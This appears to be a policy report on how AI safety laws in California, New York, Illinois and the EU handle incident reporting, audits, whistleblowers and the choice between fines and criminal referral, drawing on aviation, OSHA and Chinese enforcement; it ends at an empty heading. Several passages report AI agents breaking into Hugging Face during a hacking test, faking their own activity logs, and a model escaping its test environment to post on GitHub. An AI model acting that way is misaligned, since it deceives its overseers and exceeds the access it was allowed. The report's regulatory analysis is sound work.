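Other agencies often have evidence of a violation without realising it. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, told the state health department that it stored 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. It did not tell the Department of Homeland Security, which required a report for 400 pounds or more, and the two agencies didn't compare lists. The depot exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people. An AI oversight body would face the same problem, because the police, cybersecurity agencies and consumer regulators may each receive complaints about the same model.

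### The AI reporting rules

The AI laws rely mainly on compulsory reports. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces California's rule, and Morrison Foerster describes the one in Illinois. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports for high-risk systems (those used in areas such as hiring, medical devices and policing). For the largest general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that the act leaves open.

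| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, any appropriate authority, including the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour cases, police or a public safety agency |
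| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duty being phased in) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to work out what happened gets more time. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois deadline is harder to stretch, because an investigator can later compare the date of an engineer's message showing those facts with the date of the report.

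The 24-hour rule is the only part of California's SB 53 that can send information straight to the police. The developer chooses which authority to notify, and it doesn't have to be the Office of Emergency Services. An urgent case could therefore reach a detective who has never heard of SB 53 two weeks before the state's AI specialists learn of it.

Deadlines matter less than the definition of what has to be reported. Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, lists California's four kinds of critical safety incident:

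- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows
- outside testing, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began in a test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He may be right, but the exclusion for testing covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and outside investigators found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't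 cover the faking. The only remaining question would then be whether the faking showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53 the developer decides this first, in private, and if it decides the risk was not materially higher, the state has nothing to review.

Illinois copied the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. The EU code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, and its wording probably would have covered the intrusion, at least for any model involved that OpenAI had already put on the European market.

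In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's proposed trigger, which is conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and expose the outsider's confidential information. That would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a different escape that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model got out of its isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

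### How many reports there have been

California has published no count of incident reports for 2026. The reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal for developers and the public but gives no running total. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incidents. Until then, outsiders can't get the number through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records act.

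The number of reports could be zero. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She said no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident when the law passed. New York and Illinois have received no reports under their acts, which are not yet in force, and Illinois will not publish its first summary until 2029. The AI Office does not appear to have published a total either.

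Even a published count will be hard to interpret. Five reports could mean that five incidents happened, or that fifty happened and most went unreported. Reports from the public might have provided a check, as insurance claims do for OSHA. But the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, while it "may" review the public's.

### Audits and whistleblowers in the AI laws

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists both among the provisions that SB 53 dropped. From 2028, however, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest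 in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

These audits should be good at finding cases where a developer broke its own framework, such as by releasing a model without first running a required test. They will be weaker where the framework's commitments are vague, since those are easy to keep. The state also gets only the redacted report. The developer keeps the full copy for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so investigators who want the redacted passages will have to know to ask for them.

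California is moving the same way. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. In November a state report went further and recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but none of the report's recommendations is law yet.

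SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this narrow group to late amendments. California's older ban on retaliation covers every employee, but only for reporting a breach of law. Neither law protects an employee outside the safety team, such as an engineer who maintains servers, who reports a danger that no law forbids. Such an employee may be the first to notice that a model has slipped out of its test environment.

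An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can get a court order and legal fees, but the act provides no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and it received more than 18,000 tips in fiscal 2023. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois adds a telephone hotline at the attorney general's office. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025, and the EU's general protection against retaliation has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's attorney general will publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports from 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

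### The company holds the evidence

Nearly all of these channels start inside the company under suspicion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as deliberate. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and leaves government bodies to verify the results. The arrangement depends on that verification, but SB 53 provides few tools for it and gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a building, query a model or demand a log.

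Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for regulators to see, because no customers can complain about them and no outside researchers can test them. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose by notifying the state in writing. In Illinois, the state has to agree to a different schedule. In both states, the summary covers only the company's own assessment, so it will contain little if the company did not look for risks.

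Even a well-staffed regulator can miss violations, as aviation has shown. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing's technical pilots knew that a flight-control system called MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency's specialists did not know this and left the system out of their report on pilot training. They learned about the lower speeds after a MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018.

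Outsiders learned about the OpenAI case from the victim, journalists, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI let in. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had records for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered further disclosures, which also came from OpenAI.

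State officials used their compulsory powers only afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena is a strong tool once an official knows there is something to ask about. If the models had broken into a company with weaker monitoring and OpenAI had said nothing, Bonta would have had no reason to send one.

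### Reporting versus punishing

When regulators depend heavily on companies to report violations, fear of prosecution may keep those companies silent. Aviation regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s. American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it has no power over anybody's licence. NASA removes the names, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was their first on record in five years.

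The protection excludes accidents and criminal offences. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department without removing the filer's name. People file roughly 100,000 reports a year despite this exception, presumably because few pilots think of flying at the wrong altitude as a crime.

The fear grows when prosecutors treat ordinary error as criminal. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in December 1998, and according to the controllers, incident reports then fell by about half. By contrast, a 2001 Danish law protected aviation staff from punishment for what they reported, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

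The Danish figure overstates the effect, because many of the 980 reports concerned minor matters that nobody had reported before. Reports of dangerous losses of distance between aircraft still roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The Dutch figure comes from people who opposed the prosecution. Both cases suggest that prosecution discourages reporting, but neither isolates its effect. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable.

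That last feature is the standard reply to the argument for leniency. A company that expects trouble if it reports an incident, and probably none if it doesn't, needs a reason to report. Suppose reporting costs it *C* in fines. If it hides the incident, it has a probability *p* of being found out and paying *C* plus a further penalty *S* for its silence. Reporting is cheaper on average only if *C* is less than *p* × (*C* + *S*).

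If *C* and *S* are both $1 million, California's maximum, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, hiding costs $200,000 on average and reporting costs $1 million. Reporting would become cheaper than hiding if the penalty for silence exceeded $9 million or the chance of discovery exceeded one half. It would also become cheaper if the state cut the fine by 90 percent, to $100,000, for companies that come forward. These numbers are only illustrative, because real companies also worry about lawsuits, investors and the press, and an incident isn't always a violation. But the example shows why leniency and punishment for silence work better together, and why neither has much effect if outsiders have no way to find out what happened.

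In some fields, failing to report a danger is already a crime under American law. Companies must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about products with dangerous defects. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives who had failed to report dehumidifiers that caught fire, and in 2025 both were sentenced to more than three years in prison. They were the first individuals convicted of that offence, half a century after Congress created the reporting system.

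The Clean Water Act comes closest to combining the two ideas. A person in charge of a ship or plant who fails to immediately report an oil spill faces up to five years in prison. If they do report it, prosecutors can't use the report against them in a criminal case, except to prosecute them for lying. This protection covers people but not companies, so a plant manager has good reason to report a spill even if doing so exposes the employer to prosecution. SB 53 requires only the developer to report, and an executive who decides to keep an incident quiet faces no penalty under that law.

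## Choosing between a fine and a referral

Once an agency knows about a violation, an official has to decide whether to close the case with a fine or refer it to a prosecutor. Most of the agency's incentives favour the fine, as do some good arguments about how to regulate well.

### Why agencies prefer to fine

In June 2002 a trench collapsed and killed a 22-year-old plumber's apprentice. His employer had neither sloped nor braced the trench's sides. Another of the company's workers had died the same way in 1989, and the company then paid a $13,700 fine and promised to follow OSHA's trenching rules. OSHA called the later breach wilful, which made it a possible crime, and proposed a $90,000 penalty. It then settled for $54,000, relabelled the violation "unclassified" and did not refer the case to prosecutors.

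Bailey and Yohay, two lawyers who represent employers, explained in *The New York Times Series on OSHA* why both sides like such settlements. The employer avoids the word "wilful", which the dead worker's family could use in a lawsuit and which might attract a prosecutor. OSHA collects most of the money it asked for and usually gets the employer to agree to bigger safety improvements than it could win before a judge. Those improvements protect the people who still work there, and a prosecution might not have produced any, but the trench company had already broken one promise to OSHA.

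The agency's measures of success also favour the fine. Former OSHA officials told the New York Times that Washington valued "numbers", meaning inspections and citations, and a criminal case takes staff away from both. A grand jury investigation often lasts years before prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone.

The official also has to consider how likely a referral is to succeed. From 1982 to 2002, prosecutors declined more than half of OSHA's referrals, and only about one in 13 led to prison. Prosecutors got the credit for any conviction, and when they declined a case, OSHA had nothing new to report after months of work.

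A criminal conviction can bring a smaller fine than a regulator's penalty. After a tank of sulphuric acid collapsed at a Delaware refinery and killed a worker, OSHA settled for unclassified violations, and the state's attorney general then brought criminal charges. The company pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $46,000, less than the trench company had paid OSHA without a conviction. Delaware later raised the maximum to $250,000.

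An AI oversight body would face the same pressures, perhaps more strongly. A new office has to show legislators that it is doing something, and it can announce a $1 million penalty the day it wins one. Agencies usually keep referrals confidential, so a referral might produce no public result for years.

### China's ban on fines in place of prosecution

Chinese officials have been blunter about their motives. CECC's *Procuratorial Daily* (2005), the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's summary of a Chinese newspaper article, describes a discussion in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Police there had investigated more than 500 economic cases in the previous year and passed eight (1.5 percent) on for prosecution.

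The Hefei officials gave three reasons why police and other agencies held on to cases. Agencies wanted the fines to cover the cost of enforcement and lost that income when they handed a case over. They also saw each transfer as a loss of their power to punish. And some agencies did such poor work that their evidence could not support a prosecution.

The 1.5 percent figure covers police passing cases to prosecutors, which happens after regulators transfer cases to the police, so it isn't a referral rate for regulators. The reasons are more useful than the number because each needs a different remedy. Training can help officials gather stronger evidence, but it won't persuade an official who wants to keep the fine to give it up.

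Chinese law now forbids agencies to impose an administrative penalty in place of a criminal one when the violation is a crime. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021) gives the current text in English, with this rule in Article 8. Article 27 requires agencies to transfer suspected crimes promptly, and Article 82 provides for disciplinary action against officials who impose fines instead. Under Article 74, agencies must hand all fines to the treasury, finance departments may not return them to the agencies, and nobody may link fines to an agency's or an employee's performance review.

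Article 8 is hard to enforce because the agency is the first to decide whether a violation looks like a crime. Under Article 57, the head of the agency reviews the finished investigation and chooses between a penalty, no penalty and a transfer. If the head chooses a penalty, the case can end without a prosecutor seeing the file. Later reviewers see only the facts the inspectors recorded, and an agency that wants to keep a pollution case has little reason to weigh the waste.

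The reviewer is often a higher office in the same local government, which may have its own reasons to shield the firm. To punish anyone, that office must find that the facts amounted to a crime, although no court has considered them. China's Criminal Law also makes it an offence for officials to withhold a case from prosecutors, but only in serious circumstances and for self-interested reasons, so an official who thought the violation was minor has a ready defence.

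Article 35 of the same law gives agencies a reason to fine an offender before transferring the case. A court that imposes a criminal fine subtracts any administrative fine the offender has already received for the same violation. If the agency hasn't fined the offender by then, it no longer can, so an agency that transfers the case first may end up without a fine of its own.

Prosecutors can reduce that risk by sending cases back. Article 27 requires them to return a case that deserves only an administrative penalty. According to China Daily's *SPP issues guideline on work related to reverse transference* (2024), after prosecutors decide not to charge someone, a particular department in their office should review whether to recommend a penalty to the regulator. A regulator that trusted this procedure would lose much less by transferring a doubtful case.

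### Enforcement to raise money

An agency that benefits from penalties may also punish too much. *How Profit-Driven Law Enforcement Can Kill Businesses* (Xiao, 2024) describes Chinese police forces that travel to other provinces to arrest business owners and freeze their companies' money, a practice known in China as "deep-sea fishing". Scholars told Xiao that the police do this for the income from fines and confiscations. Internet crime gives them the opportunity because it has upset the old rules about which police force may handle a case. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, links such tactics to shortfalls in local governments' revenue.

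In these cases, the police used criminal law to raise money. A police force that profits from seizures will gladly accept a regulator's file, so a high transfer rate could be a sign of abuse.

The central government began a year-long campaign against these practices in March 2025. Hu Weilie, a vice-minister of justice, said that an alert went out whenever a locality's income from fines and confiscations rose by more than 20 percent in a year, and local officials then had to explain the increase (Caixin, *China Clamps Downs Harder on Local Government Shakedowns of Private Businesses*, 2025). In November the ministry issued a code of conduct that banned quotas for fines (Li, *China orders end to abusive corporate enforcement as economy slows*, 2025). Article 74 had already banned linking confiscated income to performance reviews for more than four years, but Hu acknowledged in December that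 some bodies were still doing this or setting targets for such income (Yang, *Efforts intensified to ease business issues*, 2025).

Yang (2026), in *China rectifies 66,000 improper enterprise-related law enforcement cases*, reported the ministry's final figures. Officials corrected more than 66,000 cases of improper enforcement, and companies recovered 30.7 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Inspections fell by 34 percent, and local authorities waived more than 11 billion yuan in fines, partly by excusing first-time and minor violations.

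The campaign also dealt with about 1,700 cases in which officials had failed to enforce the law, one for every 39 cases of overreach. The ministry was looking mainly for overreach, so the ratio doesn't measure how common each problem is. But a local official seeing those figures could reasonably conclude that transferring a big employer's case to the police is riskier than letting it go.

### The case for few referrals

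A regulator can also have good reasons to refer very few cases. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for this. It describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Officials start at the bottom, move up when a firm refuses to comply, and come back down when it co-operates. In this model, most cases should end in persuasion, and very few should reach a prosecutor.

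Part of the argument rests on a game that the political scientist John Scholz had used to describe regulation. A firm can comply or evade, and a regulator can be lenient or strict. In a single encounter, the firm saves money by evading a lenient regulator, and the regulator can gain easy credit by punishing a co-operative firm for minor technical violations. If each expects the worst of the other, they end up in an expensive fight and both do worse than if they had co-operated.

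But a regulator and a firm usually deal with each other many times. The regulator can begin leniently, punish the firm after it evades, and forgive it once it complies again. A firm that expects this response would lose years of lenient treatment by evading once, so complying is the better choice even if it cares only about money.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that many managers want to obey the law anyway. If an inspector treats such managers as criminals, they may stop volunteering information and start contesting every citation. This could hamper AI investigations, because most of the evidence is inside the company. An engineer may speak freely to an official who wants to understand why a model escaped its test environment. If the same official mentions a prosecutor, the company's lawyers will probably tell the engineer to say nothing more.

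British inspectors also kept prosecution in reserve. In *Law as Last Resort*, a study of prosecution decisions in a regulatory agency, the sociologist Keith Hawkins described how officials negotiated to avoid the cost, risk and delay of a trial.

The pyramid works only if firms believe that regulators will move up to harsher penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators could rely mostly on persuasion because they had severe penalties available. The trench company had broken the same rule twice and a worker had died each time, so a regulator following their advice would have moved up a level. OSHA instead moved down by removing the word "wilful". The theory therefore justifies making few referrals, but not OSHA's handling of repeat offenders.

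The theory fits frontier AI well in one way, because there are only a few large developers and officials will deal with each of them repeatedly. It fits badly where a first violation could cause a catastrophe, since the regulator may not get a chance to respond, so an AI regulator should probably escalate after a dangerous near miss, without waiting for harm or a second offence.

### Executive Order 14294

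Fairness is another reason for restraint, since a person can break a technical rule without knowing that it exists. President Donald Trump made this argument in *Executive Order 14294*, signed on May 9, 2025. American federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages, and nobody has a complete count of the crimes in them. *New executive order offers promising solutions on regulatory overcriminalization*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that welcomed the order, cites estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 crimes. For some of these crimes, prosecutors don't have to prove any guilty state of mind.

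The order made it federal policy to disfavour criminal enforcement of regulations and to concentrate on people who knew that what they were doing was unlawful. Agencies had a year to list every regulation they could enforce with criminal penalties, along with the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for each. The order strongly discourages the prosecution of any offence missing from the lists. It also gave agencies 45 days to publish guidance on referrals, with factors such as:

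- the harm or risk of harm
- the possible gain to the accused
- whether the accused had specialised knowledge or a licence in the field
- evidence of whether the accused knew the rule and knew the conduct was unlawful

Agencies copied these factors, and some added their own. The table draws on the SEC's *Policy Statement Concerning Agency Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025), the Department of Labor's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) and the Department of Transportation's *Guidance on DOT Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025).

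| Agency | Factors it added |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Repeat offending or a pattern of misconduct; whether the Justice Department's involvement would give investors meaningful extra protection |
| Department of Labor, which includes OSHA | Death or serious injury of an employee; especially bad conduct, such as a history of similar violations; deliberately impeding investigators; coercion of workers |
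| Department of Transportation | None |

The federal energy regulator kept its existing policy, which it considered consistent with the order, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

The AFL-CIO says OSHA has made no referrals under its statute since January 2025. The Labor Department's factors can't explain this, because they would favour referring most deadly wilful violations. The order generally discourages regulatory prosecutions, which might explain it.

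The order should have little direct effect on AI cases. It applies to federal agencies, not to the offices that California, New York and Illinois run. It defines a criminal regulatory offence as a regulation with a criminal penalty, so it doesn't cover crimes that Congress wrote into statutes, such as wire fraud and false statements. It also exempts the enforcement of national security laws, which might include a future federal AI law.

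The fairness argument is much weaker for a frontier developer than for a small business. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers who read the rules, and under SB 53 it writes the safety framework that it might break. An executive who knowingly misreports the results of a promised test to avoid delaying a release would meet all four of the order's factors. An engineer who misunderstood a new reporting form would probably meet only the specialised knowledge factor.

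### When a fine blocks a prosecution

In the European Union, fining a company may make it impossible to prosecute it later. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished again for an offence after a final conviction or acquittal. This rule, known as *ne bis in idem*, can apply to administrative fines as well as criminal sentences, as the Volkswagen case showed.

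In August 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million for selling and advertising diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. While Volkswagen's appeal was pending, prosecutors in Braunschweig, Germany, fined the company €1 billion for failing to supervise the software's development. Volkswagen paid and gave up its right to challenge the German fine, which became final on June 13, 2018. It then argued in Italy that the €5 million fine would punish it twice.

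The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed in case C-27/22, according to its 2023 press release, *The principle ne bis in idem applies to penalties*. The judges asked whether the fine was meant to punish and how severe the maximum penalty was, regardless of the label "administrative". The Italian fine met both tests, so it counted as criminal. The order in which the authorities acted didn't help Italy, because the German decision became final first.

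In practice, a company can choose which penalty to accept. If Volkswagen had paid the €5 million Italian fine at once, it could have tried to use that fine to block the €1 billion one.

The argument might still have failed, because the rule applies only when both cases rest on identical facts. eucrim's *Art. 50 of the Charter Protects Volkswagen from Further Administrative Penalties* notes that the judges left the Italian court to decide whether they did. Poor supervision in Germany and misleading advertisements in Italy are arguably different acts.

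EU law does allow a second punishment under certain conditions, which the court set out in the 2018 *Menci* case. Luca Menci, an Italian taxpayer, had received a final penalty of 30 percent of the value-added tax he had failed to pay on time, and prosecutors then charged him over the same debt. As the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-524/15 / Judgment* (2018) records, the court permitted this if national law met three conditions:

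- the two proceedings serve a general interest and have additional, complementary aims
- rules on co-ordination keep the extra burden of two cases to what is strictly necessary
- the total punishment is no heavier than the seriousness of the offence requires

In the Volkswagen case, the court also required the proceedings to be close together in time and the rules to be clear enough for a company to predict the second case. The authorities failed on co-ordination because the German and Italian offices had not worked together, although the German prosecutors knew about the Italian fine when they imposed their own. According to eucrim, the judges did not accept the difficulty of co-operating across borders as an excuse.

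A fine under the EU AI Act could therefore block a later prosecution of the same company. The fine would almost certainly count as criminal, because its purpose is to punish and its maximum is normally well above the €5 million that was severe enough in the Volkswagen case. According to a recital in the act, member states should respect the rule against double punishment (text on Hannes Snellman's site). Article 99 requires national authorities to take account of fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct, which helps to keep the total proportionate. But the act has no procedure for co-ordinating the Commission's fines with a national prosecutor's case, which prosecutors would need to rely on the *Menci* exception.

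Suppose the Commission fines a developer for giving it false test results. If a national prosecutor then charged the developer over the same results, the developer would have a strong defence. The prosecutor could still charge the manager who falsified them, because the rule protects only the person already punished. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), the court let Italian prosecutors pursue company representatives after the tax authorities had penalised their companies.

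A prosecution over a death the model caused might also survive if a court treated the death and the false report as separate events. The crimes in Ireland's AI bill avoid much of the problem because obstructing an officer is a different act from the original violation.

The rule can also work against a regulator that refers a case too quickly. Article 50 protects people after an acquittal as well as after a conviction, so a failed prosecution may prevent the regulator from imposing a fine. An order to fix a problem is less likely to be blocked, because the court said in *Menci* that a measure that merely repairs damage is not criminal in nature.

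American law is much more willing to allow both a civil penalty and a prosecution for the same conduct. In 1989 a federal bank regulator accused John Hudson and two other Oklahoma bankers of arranging unlawful loans. Hudson paid $16,500, and all three agreed to stay out of banking. Prosecutors later charged them over the same loans. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead. Judges first ask whether the legislature meant the penalty to be civil, and they override its choice only on "the clearest proof" that the penalty is really criminal.

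SB 53 calls its penalties civil, so a developer that had paid California a $1 million penalty probably couldn't use double punishment as a defence against a later criminal charge. In China, an earlier fine doesn't block a prosecution either, but it reduces the criminal fine.

### A decision guide for an AI case

An official should first check whether the facts fit an existing crime. If they don't, a civil penalty is probably the only option. If they do, HSE's *Public interest stage* gives a useful starting list of signs that favour prosecution, including wilfully giving false information about a significant risk, intentionally obstructing inspectors, ignoring an enforcement notice and repeating a breach after a formal caution. The table applies these signs to AI and adds some from the American guidance.

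| | Signs that call for a referral | Signs that call for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Statements to officials | Someone knowingly gave false test results or hid an incident | The company made an honest mistake and corrected it |
| Records | Staff deleted or changed logs because of an inquiry | Logs expired under a routine policy |
| History | The company ignored a written order or repeated a breach after a warning | It was a first breach, and the company fixed it quickly |
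| Knowledge | Messages show that a particular manager knew | The rule was unclear, or nobody understood the problem in time |
| Harm | Someone died or suffered serious injury, or narrowly escaped it | The violation created little risk |

False statements and destroyed records should usually lead to a referral even if nobody was harmed, because a regulator that depends on companies' reports can't do its job if companies lie. Serious harm alone is weaker evidence of a crime, since a careful company can still have a terrible accident.

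The order of the steps matters as well:

1. Deal with the danger. Order the company to fix the problem and keep its records, if the law allows. An order of this kind shouldn't block a prosecution, even in the EU.
2. Before discussing a settlement, decide whether the facts could be a crime and write down the reasons. OSHA's procedures call for this judgement early in an investigation of a death.
3. If they could be, speak to a prosecutor before proposing a fine.
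4. Agree on who will pursue which people and which facts. In the EU, don't let a fine against the company become final until the prosecutor has decided what to do. In the United States, the civil case can usually continue, but the settlement shouldn't promise immunity from prosecution or relabel the violation to make it look minor.
5. If the prosecutor declines, impose the fine and keep a record of why the criminal case ended. HSE's *Prosecution* tells British inspectors to record their reasons when they decide not to prosecute, and to inform the suspects and any other prosecuting agency within five working days.

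## Turning a regulator's file into criminal evidence

When an inspector refers a case, the file is usually thick, but the inspector built it to support a fine. It may lack facts that a prosecutor needs but the fine did not require, and it may contain material that a criminal court will not admit.

### What each side has to prove

A regulator usually has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred, and often doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. OSHA can fine an employer for a serious hazard the employer didn't know about but would have found with reasonable care. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a late incident report without proving why it was late.

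Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes they must also prove a guilty state of mind. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains the two usual versions in American law. People act "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know it is illegal. Some regulatory crimes require that they act "willfully", which means they also know that the law forbids what they are doing. OSHA's crime for willful violations that cause a death uses the stricter term.

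| | OSHA's citation for a wilful violation | A criminal charge over the same death |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A specific standard, or the general duty to keep a workplace free of known hazards | A specific standard |
| The violation | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Wilfulness | The employer deliberately ignored the rule or was plainly indifferent to safety | The employer actually knew of the condition and knew it was illegal |
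| The death | Not part of the case | The violation caused it |

OSHA may need only a tape measure and a few photographs to issue a citation for a collapsed trench, because its rule on sloping or bracing the walls generally applies from a depth of five feet. A prosecutor also needs a medical examiner to say that the soil killed the worker, an engineer to say that bracing would have held back that particular wall, and proof of what the employer knew. The plumbing company whose apprentice died in 2002 had promised OSHA thirteen years earlier to follow the trenching rules. That is about the strongest evidence of knowledge a prosecutor can get, and most files have nothing like it.

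A conviction can be overturned if it rests on what a company should have known rather than what it knew. A jury convicted Ladish Malting, a Wisconsin company, after a fire escape gave way and killed a worker. In 1998 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had let jurors convict on what the company should have known, which would have been enough for an OSHA fine.

Small doubts also add up. If an investigator is 90 percent sure of each of the four elements, and the doubts are independent, the investigator is only 66 percent sure of all four. That is comfortably enough for a fine but a weak basis for a prosecution.

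The same gap will appear in AI cases. If a developer sends officials a false summary of its safety tests, the attorney general has to show under SB 53 that the statement was false or misleading, and the developer can avoid liability by showing that it was made reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever filed the summary knew it was false, so the investigator needs the drafts and the messages about them as well as the summary.

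### Evidence that a criminal court will accept

Article 54 of China's Criminal Procedure Law lets criminal courts use physical evidence, documents, recordings and electronic data that an administrative agency collected while enforcing the law. The list leaves out witness statements, so the police normally interview the same people again. Unlike a barrel of waste, a witness's account depends on who asked for it and under what pressure. Repeating the interviews takes time, and accounts can change in the meantime. A worker who told the pollution bureau in March that the boss had ordered the dumping may tell the police in June that nobody ordered anything.

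The United States has different rules. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a jury in a civil trial can usually read the factual findings of an official investigation, but prosecutors can't use those findings against a defendant. The Supreme Court also held in 2009, in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, that a laboratory certificate identifying a drug is not enough by itself and the analyst has to testify. If a state contractor reports that a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 200 tests, the report alone might be enough to win a civil case. In a criminal case, the person who ran the tests will probably have to testify and answer the defence lawyer's questions. Ordinary business records, such as the company's daily logs, can generally be used in criminal trials too.

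Compelled answers are the riskiest evidence in the file. Regulators can often force people to answer questions, which helps them learn quickly what happened, but a criminal court may not accept the answers. Ernest Saunders ran the brewer Guinness in 1986, when it bought a rival with the help of a secret scheme to prop up its own share price. Government inspectors questioned him nine times, and he could have been jailed for up to two years if he had refused to answer. Prosecutors later read the transcripts to the jury over three days. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers had breached his right not to incriminate himself.

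The court made an exception for material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or a blood sample. That exception would cover an agent's logs and an engineer's old emails, but not the engineer's forced explanation of why the monitoring was off.

British safety inspectors can compel answers under the Health and Safety at Work Act, but the act bars prosecutors from using those answers against the person who gave them. An inspector who suspects a particular manager therefore has to hold a voluntary interview under caution, warning the manager that the answers may become evidence. The inspector has to choose between the two before asking the first question.

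In the United States, people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but companies can't, and an employee who holds company records has to hand them over. Compelling testimony by granting immunity can still endanger a prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on the televised testimony, and prosecutors dropped the case. Legislators holding hearings on an AI disaster could easily undermine a prosecution in the same way.

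### Running both cases at once

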